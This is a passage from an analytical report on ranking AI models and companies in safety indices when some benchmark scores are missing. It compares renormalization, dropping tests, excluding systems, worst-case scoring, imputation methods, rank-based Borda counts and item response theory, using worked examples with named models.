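| Drug trials | 10 drugs, 6 hospitals | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 |
| Self-driving cars | 10 systems, 6 environments | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 |
| Cybersecurity | 8 products, 6 attack types | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 |

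The difficulty gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest tests on the scale Kang used to generate the results. In the cybersecurity setting, a gap of 3.5 means the best product would stop about 97% of the easiest attacks and half of the hardest.

A correlation of 0.809 may sound respectable, but for eight products it describes a poor ranking. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank errors) ÷ (n³ − n)

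For eight products, a rank correlation of 0.809 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 16. Kang reports that averaging moved one product from second place to fifth, which accounts for 9, and another from third to first, which accounts for 4. The remaining 3 must come from three products that each moved one place. Averaging therefore put five of the eight products in the wrong position, including the one it ranked first.

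This happens through the mechanism in the error formula. Kang gives the example of a strong system that takes only hard tests and a weak one that takes only easy tests. With the right difficulties, both pass 73% of the time, so their averages don't show which system is stronger.

Kang also varied the amount of missing data and the difficulty gap separately, in 150 combinations with 10 systems and 10 tests. When Kang removed results according to test difficulty, the correlation fell as low as 0.24, with 70% of results missing and the largest difficulty gap. When Kang removed results at random, the lowest correlation was 0.77. Among the combinations with at least 40% missing, the correlation fell short of 1 by an average of 0.118 when removal depended on difficulty and 0.057 when it was random. Random removal still lowers the correlation somewhat because a few systems lose mostly easy or mostly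 hard tests by chance.

These numbers can't be assumed to hold for real safety indices, because Kang deliberately designed the gaps to cause problems. In the cybersecurity setting, a weak product called "Fake Secure" was tested on only the three easiest attacks, while the strongest, "True Secure", was tested mostly on hard ones. The correlation of 0.809 was also the same for all 20 seeds, which suggests it reflects one particular pattern of gaps more than a general tendency.

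The simulations are even more favorable to Kang's preferred alternative, item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together, because Kang used that theory's own model to generate the data. They do establish the direction of the effect. Averaging works on complete data, works fairly well when gaps are random, and can fail badly when some systems skip the hard tests.

Kang suggests that simple averages are adequate when more than 95% of results are present and the tests differ little in difficulty. Without Meta, the CAIS table has 47 of its 48 scores, or 98%. But its tests differ a great deal in difficulty. Average scores for the seven fully tested models range from 19 on TextQuests Harm to 81 on the virology test. A high percentage for the whole table also doesn't rule out a distorted average for Qwen, which has the only missing score.

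### A published formula that rescales the weights

Some AI evaluations write renormalization into their scoring formula. Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SecLens*, score 12 models on how well they find security flaws in software. They measure up to 35 aspects of performance, which they call dimensions, and combine them differently for five kinds of user, such as a chief information security officer or a head of engineering. Each user profile spreads 80 points of weight over 12 to 16 dimensions. The score is

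D = 100 × (sum of wᵢsᵢ over the available dimensions) ÷ (sum of wᵢ over the available dimensions)

where sᵢ is the model's score on dimension i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the dimension's weight. The denominator is the weight of the available dimensions, not the full 80 points.

Halder and colleagues need this because they test models in two ways. In one, the model gets tools and a copy of the whole code repository. In the other, it gets a piece of code in the prompt and no tools, so there is no tool use to score. Tool use carries 18 of the 80 points in the profile that judges whether a model can work as an autonomous agent. Without tools, at most 62 points of weight remain, and the formula scales them up to cover the full range.

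This is a safer use of renormalization than the Qwen case. The exclusions that Halder and colleagues list apply to a whole way of testing or a whole data set, so every model in the same run loses the same dimensions and the scores within that run remain comparable. One model's score with tools is not comparable to another's without them, even though both run from 0 to 100 and use the same letter grades. Using the same formula in an index where each model lacked different dimensions would reproduce Qwen's problem.

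### When renormalization is good enough

Renormalization has two advantages. Anyone can check it with a calculator, and the builder doesn't have to defend an invented score for a named company. The Global Innovation Index, which ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators, has always used it. Lagüera González and colleagues, who audited the index, say its developers want a method that is transparent and easy to replicate. When the auditors filled the gaps with two kinds of estimate instead, the ranking as a whole hardly changed.

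That result is largely due to the size of the index. If all 78 indicators counted equally, a missing score 30 points below a country's average would change its total by 0.4 points, compared with 5 points in a six-test index. The developers also leave out any economy with data for less than 66% of the indicators in either half of the index. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire were still exceptions. Their ranks for innovation output depended heavily on how the auditors filled the gaps, although they lacked only 16% and 8% of the output indicators, respectively.

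Renormalization can also be much better than counting blanks as zero, as a careless builder would. Saisana and colleagues warn that Excel gives blank cells a value of 0, which is a perfect score on an index where low scores are safe. If a spreadsheet had counted Qwen's blank as zero and divided by six, Qwen would have averaged 46.9 and taken third place from Grok.

On HELM Safety, where high scores are safe, a false zero instead makes a model look less safe. Counting Gemini's suspicious zero on the social-bias test BBQ would put it seventh of eight. The published average leaves the zero out, which puts Gemini level with Grok in fourth. That ranking is surely closer to the truth, even though leaving out the zero is equivalent to assuming a BBQ score of 0.87, on a test where the other models range from 0.14 to 1.00.

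Renormalization is defensible for a small safety index when the reason a score is missing is unrelated to what it would likely have been, systems tend to score about as well on the missing test as on the others, and the systems ranked next to the incomplete one have scores far from its own. Qwen meets neither the second nor the third condition, and nobody has published the reason for its missing score. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 is still reliable, because Claude leads by 21.5 points and Qwen would have needed a red-teaming score of about −73 to catch up.

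## Dropping components, excluding systems or scoring a gap as the worst result

Renormalization gives Qwen a red-teaming score that nobody measured. An index builder who doesn't want to estimate anything can drop the red-teaming test for every model, leave Qwen out of the ranking, or give Qwen the worst score the test allows. The table shows how each rule affects the CAIS results, with each model's place in parentheses. A lower average means a safer model.

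| Model | Renormalized | Test dropped | Qwen excluded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 (1) | 32.9 (1) | 34.8 (1) | 34.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 (2) | 42.4 (3) | 42.3 (2) | 42.3 (2) |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 (3) | 38.5 (2) | 47.1 (3) | 47.1 (3) |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 (4) | 50.3 (4) | 54.5 (4) | 54.5 (4) |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | 56.3 (5) | 56.3 (7) | – | 63.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 (6) | 55.6 (6) | 57.7 (5) | 57.7 (5) |
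| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 (7) | 54.1 (5) | 60.2 (6) | 60.2 (6) |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 69.3 (8) | 64.9 (8) | 69.3 (7) | 69.3 (8) |

Claude comes first, GLM fourth and Mistral last under every rule. The order of the others depends on the choice.

### Ranking on the common subset

The *common subset* consists of the components for which every ranked system has a score. Without Meta's untested model, the common subset is five of the six CAIS tests, all but Agent Red Teaming. Qwen's average stays at 56.3, but its rivals' averages now cover the same five tests, and DeepSeek's and Gemini's fall below Qwen's. Qwen therefore drops from fifth to seventh.

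This rule is attractive because the reason for the gap doesn't matter. Whether Alibaba blocked the red-teaming test or CAIS ran out of time, the comparison on the other five tests is equally fair, because it uses no red-teaming scores.

The drawback is that the builder has thrown away seven real results to deal with one missing one, and the index no longer measures the same thing. Grok passes GPT-5.5 into second place and DeepSeek passes Gemini, although all four models have complete scores. For two fully tested systems, the effect of dropping a component with weight w follows from

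full difference = (1 − w) × difference on the kept components + w × difference on the dropped one

On the five kept tests, Grok is on average 4.0 points safer than GPT-5.5, which gives it a 3.3-point advantage in the full index. GPT-5.5 is 48.6 points safer on red-teaming, which adds 8.1 points in its favor. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by 4.8 points on six tests but trails by 4.0 on five. The five-test ranking would be a poor guide for someone choosing a model to run as an agent with access to email and files, because its second-placed model scores 90.1 on the only test of whether attackers can take over an agent.

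Among the seven fully tested models, dropping the miscalibration test, Machiavelli or TextQuests Harm would not change the order. Dropping the virology test would swap one pair of neighbours, and dropping MASK or Agent Red Teaming would swap two pairs. The order would survive without the miscalibration test because that test ranks the models much as the other five do, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The same correlation for Agent Red Teaming is 0.57, so the other tests are a poor substitute for it. Removing Machiavelli or TextQuests Harm would not change the order because the models' scores on each are too close together to have much influence.

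HELM Safety gives a second example. If Gemini's suspicious zero on the social-bias test BBQ is really a gap, the common subset is the other four tests, and Gemini falls from joint fourth to sixth. Dropping BBQ because of Gemini's gap also moves Mistral above GLM, since it removes Mistral's worst result (0.14) and GLM's best (1.00).

The common subset also shrinks as an index includes more systems, since one system's gap removes a component for all of them. Adding Meta's Muse Spark to the CAIS ranking would leave no common tests. The responsible-AI results that Stanford HAI collected have no common tests either, because four of the seven developers reported none of the nine. An index builder has to exclude some systems to get a common subset from such data.

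#### When a smaller set of tests is enough

There is good evidence that rankings can stay stable when a test is cut heavily, as long as every system takes the same reduced test. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) looked for ways to make agent testing cheaper, since one run of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs a median of $163. Using data from eight benchmarks and more than 70 model configurations, Ndzomga kept only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails don't help rank the agents. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks.

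With the best method of choosing tasks, the rank correlation with the full benchmark ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 across five kinds of trial. Even in the hardest trial, 90% of pairs of agents stayed in the right order. The scores themselves were harder to predict, with the reduced tests explaining 90% of their variation in the easiest trial and 54% in the worst.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found that twelve models rank in almost exactly the same order whether the same harmful requests are made plainly or inside jailbreak prompts, although far fewer of the plain requests succeed.

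These results support dropping some questions from a test more than dropping a whole test from an index. The tasks in one benchmark are meant to measure a single ability, whereas the tests in an index can measure separate ones, such as resisting attackers and admitting uncertainty. Ndzomga also chose which tasks to keep, while an index builder loses whichever test has the missing score. And a ranking can order most pairs correctly but still make an important mistake. The five-test CAIS ranking keeps 19 of the 21 pairs of fully tested models in order, which is also 90%, but puts the wrong model in second place.

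#### Dimensions missing for everyone

A builder can also leave a dimension out from the start. The tables then show no gap, and every system has 100% coverage, because coverage counts only the components the index includes.

The Future of Life Institute leaves the protection of model weights against theft out of its index. It calls such protection a critical practice but can't assess it, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. Instead, it evaluates how companies assess cybersecurity risks. This amounts to applying a common-subset rule at the design stage, and it has the same drawback, since companies get neither credit for excellent protection nor a penalty for terrible protection.

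Indices with different dimensions can disagree even when each is complete. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published risk-management plans of twelve companies on 65 criteria for the nonprofit SaferAI. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers many company practices beyond these plans. A company with a detailed plan and weak practice could score well with SaferAI and badly with AI Lab Watch, even if both sets of scores were accurate.

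The FLI index shows how large the effect can be, because its Safety Frameworks domain uses indicators that SaferAI developed. In that domain, Meta has a C- and Google DeepMind a C, a difference of 0.3 grade points, but their overall scores are 0.69 apart. xAI ranks fifth on frameworks alone, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, which have published no framework, but seventh when the other five domains are included. A ranking of frameworks is useful as long as nobody presents it as a ranking of safety.

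### Excluding systems with too little data

Instead of dropping a component, the builder can exclude any system whose coverage is below a minimum. The case for this is that some systems have so few scores that any rank would be misleading, and leaving them unranked is more honest than guessing.

The usual starting point is the European Commission's 65% figure, which doesn't appear in the OECD handbook's chapters on selecting variables and on missing data. The handbook cites a different rule of thumb, against deleting incomplete cases if more than 5% of a variable's values are missing. One of the eight red-teaming scores (12.5%) is missing, so by that rule Qwen should stay.

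Qwen would also meet the 65% minimum, because it has five of the six scores, or 83%. A model could even lack two scores and still pass, with 67% coverage. Its full score could then fall anywhere in a 33-point range, which is almost as wide as the gap between Claude in first place and Mistral in last. The 65% minimum works for an index with dozens of indicators, but it is too lax for one with six.

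Larger indices often set several minimums at once. The *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, requires data for at least 35 indicators of innovation inputs and 15 of outputs to meet the 66% minimum. Each economy also needs scores in at least two of the three sub-pillars in every pillar. Without that second condition, an economy could meet the 66% minimum with almost no data on its institutions, for example. The thresholds kept 110 economies out of the 2025 ranking, but the 139 that remained have 93.6% of the world's population.

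Excluding systems is harder to justify in an AI safety index. If FLI applied the 65% minimum within each domain, it would exclude Meta, which ranks fourth overall, because of its gaps in Current Harms.

The order in which a builder applies the same coverage rules can also change the ranking. *Assessing the statistical quality of Composite Indicators*, a set of slides by Caperna and Papadimitriou for the UN's telecommunications agency, recommends that each system have 65–75% of its indicators and that each indicator have data for at least 80% of systems. In the CAIS table, seven of the nine companies (78%) have a red-teaming score. A builder who checks the tests first would therefore drop Agent Red Teaming, and Grok would come second. Checking the companies first would instead remove Meta, which raises the test's coverage to seven of eight (88%), so the test would stay and GPT-5.5 would come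 second.

#### What disappears with an excluded system

Excluding a system because some of its scores are missing also hides the scores it has. A ranking without Qwen would leave out its 99.5 on the virology test, which means it gives almost as much help with hazardous questions as the test can measure.

Excluding systems with missing scores can also make an industry look safer than it is. According to the OECD, deleting incomplete cases gives unbiased results only if the deleted cases are a random sample of all cases. If FLI had ranked only the five companies that answered its survey, the average overall score would have been 1.83 instead of 1.27, and none of the three failing grades would have appeared.

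Similarly, SaferAI's ranking covers only companies with a published framework. Cohere comes last with 8%, while DeepSeek, which has no framework, doesn't appear. Excluding such companies was reasonable because Stelling and colleagues set out to assess documents, but a hasty reader could conclude that Cohere takes less care than DeepSeek.

A publisher can avoid much of this by leaving a system out of the ranking but keeping it in the report. The SDG Index, which ranks countries on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, has a dashboard of results for every UN member, including those it doesn't rank.

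### Scores that depend on who else is ranked

Excluding a system from the CAIS ranking doesn't change the other systems' averages, because CAIS averages raw scores on fixed scales. But if an index uses min-max scaling with observed endpoints, removing the system with the highest or lowest score changes the scores of those that remain.

Suppose a builder applies min-max scaling to the five tests that all eight models took, so that the safest score on each becomes 0 and the least safe 100. Qwen averages 69.6. If the builder then excludes Mistral and rescales, Qwen's average rises to 84.8, although its raw scores are unchanged. Mistral had the worst scores on miscalibration, MASK and Machiavelli. Without it, Qwen has the worst scores on miscalibration and Machiavelli, so it gets 100 on both. Excluding Qwen instead would not have changed any other model's rescaled scores, because Qwen has neither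 the best nor the worst score on any test.

The order stays the same in this case, but it changes with win rates, another common way of combining tests. A system's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. It equals the Borda count from the previous section divided by the number of comparisons. With eight models and five tests, each model has 35 comparisons, which falls to 30 when Mistral is excluded.

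| Model | Win rate with Mistral | Win rate without Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% | 38.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 45.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | 38.6% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 30.0% |

When Mistral is excluded, GLM overtakes Gemini, and DeepSeek overtakes Qwen. Gemini had beaten Mistral on all five tests, though only narrowly on TextQuests Harm (18.8 to 19.5, where lower is better). GLM scored 22.0 on that test and lost to Mistral, but won the other four. Gemini therefore loses five wins and GLM only four, which is enough to reverse their order even though their own scores are unchanged.

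WIPO uses min-max scaling with observed extremes, and it lists the inclusion or exclusion of economies among the reasons a country's rank changes from year to year. The ICT Development Index, which Caperna and Papadimitriou reviewed, uses fixed endpoints. Fixed endpoints are better for a safety index, because the companies and models it covers change with every edition.

### Scoring a gap as the worst result

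Worst-case scoring keeps every component and every system. The worst possible score on Agent Red Teaming is 100, so Qwen's total rises from 281.6 to 381.6 and its average to 63.6, which puts it seventh. Any score above 79.8 would also put Qwen seventh, and three of the seven models that took the test scored higher than that.

Scoring a gap as the worst result puts a bound on the full average. Qwen's can't be worse than 63.6, whatever the reason for the gap. A system that beats fully tested rivals under this rule would also beat them with its true scores, and no other rule in the table guarantees that. The rule also means a developer can't improve its score by hiding a bad result.

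Worst-case scoring misleads readers when a publisher presents the bound as a measurement. Meta's Muse Spark has no CAIS scores, so this method gives it an average of 100 and puts it ninth, more than 30 points behind Mistral. A model that failed every test as badly as possible would also get 100. GPT-5.6, which outsiders couldn't test at first, would have scored 100 too, and then appeared much safer on the day of its public release.

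#### When silence is the thing being measured

In a transparency index, zero is the correct score for an item that a developer doesn't disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers first published in 2023, assesses how open AI developers are. Because such an index measures disclosure, nondisclosure is an observed result and leaves no missing score to estimate.

Scores for written commitments work in much the same way. The median company in the SaferAI study scores 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, because most frameworks don't mention one. The zero describes the frameworks accurately, but a safety index that copied it would imply that the company has nobody in the role, which the framework alone can't establish.

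FLI's grading scale describes an F for Risk Assessment as both "No credible assessment" and "serious harm uncontrolled". A reviewer who finds no published assessment has evidence that no credible assessment exists, but not necessarily that serious harm is uncontrolled, because the company might have tested its model carefully and kept the results private.

Supporters of worst-case scoring can fairly reply that safety nobody has demonstrated should earn no credit. Outsiders can't see inside AI companies, and it would be odd to reward a company for what it might be doing in private. Stelling and colleagues, who took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, argue that without more binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether current practices are adequate. Someone deciding whether to allow a model's release can reasonably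 treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse.

But a ranking also compares systems with each other, and in that comparison, giving a system no credit for a missing result is different from giving it the worst score. Worst-case scoring puts Qwen (63.6) behind DeepSeek (60.2). DeepSeek's score of 90.9 on Agent Red Teaming shows that attackers do very well against it, but nobody has published a score for Qwen. A buyer who switched from Qwen to DeepSeek because of that ranking would be choosing a system known to be vulnerable to these attacks over one whose vulnerability is unknown.

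Missing information is stronger evidence of a bad result when a good result would have been publicly visible. FLI found no public bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Such a programme only works if outsiders can find it, so it is fair to score these companies as having none. But a company can easily run internal tests in secret, so a lack of published tests is weaker evidence that it ran none.

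Missing information sometimes favours the company. If a developer doesn't say whether outsiders can get a model's weights or fine-tune it, FLI assumes they can't. For weights, this is the safer state, so the rule is close to best-case scoring. The assumption is sensible because people would notice if a company had released the weights of its best model.

The reason codes also help in deciding when to score a gap as the worst result. This is easiest to defend when a developer has a result and chooses to withhold it. It is hard to defend when testers couldn't access the system, and wrong when the test doesn't apply, as with image watermarking for Llama 4.

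#### One zero under a geometric mean

Worst-case scoring becomes far harsher if the builder uses a geometric mean. With weights that sum to one, the formula is

Gₛ = xₛ₁^w₁ × xₛ₂^w₂ × … × xₛₙ^wₙ

where higher scores are better. Its limit on offsetting is often welcome in a safety index, since good manners in a text adventure shouldn't compensate for help with a biological weapon. Caperna and Papadimitriou define the geometric mean only for positive numbers, however, and worst-case scoring produces zeros.

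To apply a geometric mean to the CAIS results, the builder first subtracts each score from 100 so that higher is safer. Qwen's missing red-teaming score, filled in as 100, becomes 0. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, Qwen's composite score is also 0, however well it does on the other five tests. If the builder had filled the gap with 99, the composite score would have been 12.3. The same one-point change would move an arithmetic mean by less than 0.2.

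DeepSeek and Mistral also score zero, because both have a measured 100 on the virology test. Qwen would tie with them for last place, and the composite scores would not show that only Qwen's zero comes from a missing score.

A builder can avoid the zeros by setting a small positive floor for rescaled scores, but the composite then depends on the floor chosen. Qwen's composite score would be 12.3 with a floor of 1 on its missing score and 18.0 with a floor of 10, and nothing in the data favours one floor over the other. An index that uses a geometric mean should therefore not score a missing result as the worst. It is better to leave the affected system unranked and show its available scores separately.

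## Estimating the missing scores

Renormalization fills in Qwen's missing score using only Qwen's own results, and worst-case scoring uses no results. Imputation methods also use other models' scores. They range from filling in an average to fitting a statistical model of every system and test, and the more elaborate ones need far more data than most safety indices have.

### The component's mean

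The simplest method fills a gap with the average of other systems' scores on the same component. In the table printed by the Future of Life Institute, the seven models with an Agent Red Teaming result average 71.67. Using that figure for Qwen's missing score gives Qwen an average of 58.88 across six components, which puts it sixth, between Gemini (57.7) and DeepSeek (60.2). Using the median, 75.8, also puts Qwen sixth.

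This method assumes Qwen is a typical model on this test and ignores everything else known about it. Meta's Muse Spark, which has no CAIS scores, would get the mean on all six tests, giving it an average of 53.1 and fourth place.

An index builder can test imputation methods by hiding known scores, as in the earlier check on renormalization. *Quality and Sensitivity of Composite Indicators for Sustainable Development* (Güdemann and Münnich, 2023) describes this check, which comes from the OECD handbook. Hiding the seven known red-teaming scores one at a time and filling each with the mean of the other six gives an average error of 20.3 points. Filling each with the model's own average on the other five tests, as renormalization does, gives an average error of 23.6 points. Using the mean is only slightly more accurate, but it overestimates some scores and underestimates others, while most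 of the errors from renormalization make models look safer.

### Regression on the other components

Regression estimates a system's missing component score from its other scores. The builder fits a line to the systems with complete data and uses it to predict the missing value. This assumes that the relationship between components is the same for systems with and without the score.

With so few models, it makes sense to start with a single predictor, each model's average on the other five tests. The fitted line is

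red-teaming score = 17.4 + 1.123 × average on the other five

For Qwen, whose average is 56.3, this gives an estimated score of 80.6. Its composite score becomes 60.4, and it drops to seventh, just behind DeepSeek. But the 95% prediction interval runs from 26 to 135, even though the test's maximum score is 100, and it includes values that would put Qwen anywhere from fourth to seventh.

Using the five tests as separate predictors keeps more information, but the builder then has to estimate six numbers (an intercept and five slopes) from only seven models. The prediction for Qwen is 77.2, which looks reasonable, but its 95% interval is plus or minus 364 points. When Grok's score is hidden, the same regression predicts about −2,900, compared with a true score of 90.1.

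The single-predictor line has an average error of 17.5 points in the hiding test, the best so far, but seven models are too few to show that it is better than the mean. More models would help, and the Center for AI Safety has tested earlier ones, including Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 33.6. However, successive versions of Claude probably resemble each other, so ten of them would give a builder less information about Qwen than ten models from different developers.

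### The nearest similar system

Hot-deck imputation fills in a missing score by copying it from a similar system, known as the donor. The builder chooses a measure of similarity and uses the closest system that has the score. The filled value is always one that a real system obtained, so it can't be an impossible score such as 135 or −2,900. The builder assumes that systems with similar scores on the available components also have similar scores on the missing one.

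Qwen's nearest neighbour is DeepSeek, measured by straight-line distance across the other five tests. Copying DeepSeek's 90.9 gives Qwen an average of 62.1 and seventh place. But the tests with the widest spread of scores most influence straight-line distance. If the builder first divides each test's scores by their standard deviation, the nearest neighbour is Gemini, and copying its 68.0 gives Qwen an average of 58.3 and sixth place.

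| Method | Estimated red-teaming score | Qwen's average | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own average (renormalization) | 56.3 | 56.3 | 5 |
| Nearest system, standardised scores | 68.0 | 58.3 | 6 |
| Component's mean | 71.7 | 58.9 | 6 |
| Regression on five tests separately | 77.2 | 59.8 | 6 |
| Regression on the five-test average | 80.6 | 60.4 | 7 |
| Nearest system, raw scores | 90.9 | 62.1 | 7 |

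The hot deck works badly here because a table of eight models has few good donors. With straight-line distance, its average error in the hiding test is 28.8 points, worse than using the mean. Claude and Grok are each other's nearest neighbours on the other five tests, yet their red-teaming scores are 45.6 points apart.

The same problem is milder in larger tables. Güdemann and Münnich built an index of sustainable economic development from 13 indicators for 20 countries, only a quarter of which had complete data. They compared mean imputation, hot-deck imputation and a form of multiple imputation. Two countries swapped places when hot-deck imputation replaced multiple imputation, and another two swapped when mean imputation replaced it.

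### Multiple imputation

All the methods so far fill each gap with a single number, which then counts as a measured score in the index. Multiple imputation preserves the uncertainty about the missing score. The builder draws several plausible values for each gap to produce several completed tables, then calculates the index from each table. The average of the results is the estimate, and their spread shows how much uncertainty the gaps add to the index.

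For Qwen, the builder could draw values from the range around 80.6, the single-predictor regression's estimate, capping them at 100. About half of the draws would put Qwen seventh, a quarter would put it sixth, and the rest would put it fifth or fourth. Reporting those proportions is more informative than reporting seventh place alone, but they are only as reliable as the regression.

A much larger case is the 2002 Environmental Sustainability Index, which combined 68 variables for 142 countries. *Diagnostics for Multivariate Imputations* (Abayomi, Gelman and Levy, 2004) reports that 22% of the data were missing. Every country had at least one gap, so ranking only countries with complete data would have excluded them all. The previous year's edition had filled each gap with the lowest of three regression predictions.

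For 2002, the team used a chain of regressions:

1. Put the variables in order, from the fewest gaps to the most.
2. Predict the missing values of the first variable from all the others, and draw random values around those predictions.
3. Do the same for each later variable, using the values already filled in.
4. Repeat the whole cycle until the regressions settle down.
5. Run the procedure ten times to get ten complete tables, and average them to calculate the index.

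The team dropped several variables that it judged unfit for imputation, and in the end it imputed about 19% of the data.

The procedure assumes that values are missing at random, given the other variables, which Abayomi and colleagues doubt is realistic. Poorer countries and those with low sustainability scores had more gaps, and they suggest that poor countries may be both less able and less motivated to report. Recorded national income can partly account for differences in ability, but a government's wish to hide a bad result depends on the missing result itself.

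One proposed check is whether the filled-in values look plausible. Suppose a school measures the heights of 450 of its 500 boys, and the tallest are away at a volleyball match. An imputation model fitted to the other boys would give the absent players ordinary heights. The completed data would lack very tall boys, and anyone who knows that heights follow a bell curve would notice. Nobody knows what the distribution of red-teaming scores should look like, so a safety index can't rely on this check.

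### Imputing components or the composite

A builder can fill in each missing component or estimate the composite score directly, and the difference is large for Qwen. Giving Qwen the average composite score of the seven complete models, 52.3, would put it fourth. That would be a poor choice because it discards five real results to replace one missing result.

The choice is harder when there are many gaps. Rombach, Gray and colleagues (2018) studied this choice in *Multiple imputation for patient reported outcome measures in randomised controlled trials*, using health questionnaires from a knee replacement trial. They removed answers from complete questionnaires, filled the gaps by multiple imputation at each level, and compared the results with the true values over 1,000 simulations.

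Imputing the total score was more accurate with 200 patients or fewer. Imputing individual answers was more accurate when most of the incomplete questionnaires had only some answers missing, because it used the answers patients gave. With 500 patients or more, the methods gave similar results. Small samples also caused the software to fail. With 100 patients and 5% of them missing data, one method of imputing individual answers on the knee questionnaire failed to produce a result in 88% of runs.

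*Practical strategies for handling breakdown of multiple imputation procedures* says that recommendations on whether to impute component scores or totals are unclear, and notes that imputing totals can give less precise estimates. In a safety index, the choice can reasonably depend on how many of a system's scores are missing. If a system lacks one test out of six, the builder should keep the other five scores and estimate only the missing one. If it lacks nearly all of them, estimating each component separately adds work but no evidence, and leaving the system unranked is better than estimating either the components or the total.

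### Partial rankings and the Borda count

Researchers who compare language models came to this problem later than economists. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a new problem for the field: how to rank systems when some have no score for an entire task. Earlier papers had usually dropped the data or ignored the gap. The 2023 method uses only the order of the systems on each test, so the scores don't need to share a scale.

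Suppose A beats B on a test that C did not take. Three complete rankings fit that result: C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C. The method treats all three as equally likely and records how often each system beats each of the others.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| B | 0 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 1 |

This is the *pairwise matrix*. Each row sums to that system's expected Borda points, which are the number of rivals it is expected to beat. If all three systems take a second test and finish in the order B, C, A, they get 2, 1 and 0 more points respectively. The totals are then 7/3 for B, 2 for C and 5/3 for A, so B ranks first.

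Listing every compatible ranking quickly becomes impossible as the number of systems grows. Himmi and colleagues derive formulas that give the matrix directly, using computation that grows with the cube of the number of systems.

C gets one point on the test it missed, halfway between none and two. With N systems, an untested system always gets (N − 1)/2 points, because the method treats every position as equally likely. The method is therefore a version of mean imputation for ranks, and like mean imputation, it ignores how the system did on other tests.

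On the CAIS table, Qwen gets 3.5 points for red-teaming and 17 in total, which puts it sixth again. The method also removes a distortion in the ordinary Borda count, which gave GPT-5.5 only six points for the best red-teaming score. GPT-5.5 now gets 6.875, because it certainly beats six models and beats Qwen in seven of the eight positions Qwen could hold.

But using ranks also changes the top of the table. GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude, 32.9 points to 30.8, and would do so wherever Qwen ranked on the red-teaming test. Claude's score on the virology test is 41.7 points safer than GPT-5.5's, but a Borda count counts that lead only as two places. An index of dangerous behaviour shouldn't discard the size of such a difference without a good reason.

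#### How well it worked

Himmi and colleagues compared the method with averaging the available scores on four language benchmarks. They deleted scores at random and used Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) to compare each approach's new ranking with its ranking on the full data. With 5% to 40% of scores missing, τ was more than 0.10 higher for the method than for averaging. The two approaches picked the same winner in only 10% to 52% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

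This shows that the ranking is more stable, not that it is right, because each method was compared only with its own earlier ranking. Some of the benchmarks also mix measures with very different scales, such as accuracy and vocabulary size, which favoured ranks. The scores were deleted at random, which creates the easiest kind of gap to handle.

The paper also gives a margin of error for each pair of systems:

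c = √(−ln δ ÷ 2z)

Here z is the number of comparisons between the two systems and δ is the accepted chance of error. If one system's share of wins is within c of one half, the data are not enough to tell which is better. With six tests and δ = 0.1, c is 0.44, so a system has to win all six comparisons to be judged better. Only three of the 21 pairs of fully tested CAIS models meet that standard. Claude and Mistral are not one of those pairs, because Mistral did slightly better on TextQuests Harm.

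### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that system s passes question j is

P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₛ − bⱼ)))

Here θₛ is the system's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of a pass is 50%. The *discrimination* aⱼ sets how sharply that chance increases as ability rises above difficulty. On a safety test, a pass might mean refusing a dangerous request.

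IRT doesn't need to fill in missing scores. The software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed results most likely, and skips the combinations that nobody tested. If a system took only hard questions, its ability estimate accounts for their difficulty, which the software calculates from the results of other systems that took them. This works only if the tests overlap enough. In Kang's simulations, every system took at least two tests and every test had at least three systems.

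IRT recovered the true ranking almost perfectly. In Kang's four settings, its average rank correlation with the truth was never below 0.996, while simple averaging had a correlation as low as 0.81. In the larger set of simulations, IRT's correlation stayed at 0.993 or above even with 70% of the results missing.

Kang argues that generating the simulated data from IRT's own formula doesn't make the test circular, because both methods were given the same data and only a simulation has a known true order. That is a fair defence of the finding that averaging can fail, but a weaker defence of IRT, since real models' scores may not follow the formula. Kang accepts that IRT still needs validation on real data. The simulations also fixed which results would be missing before generating any of them, so they did not test what happens when developers hide bad scores.

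### A working index with most of its scores missing

The best-known use of this approach for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It measures capability, not safety, but it shows what combining incomplete benchmarks involves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so about 81% were missing. The index now has 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

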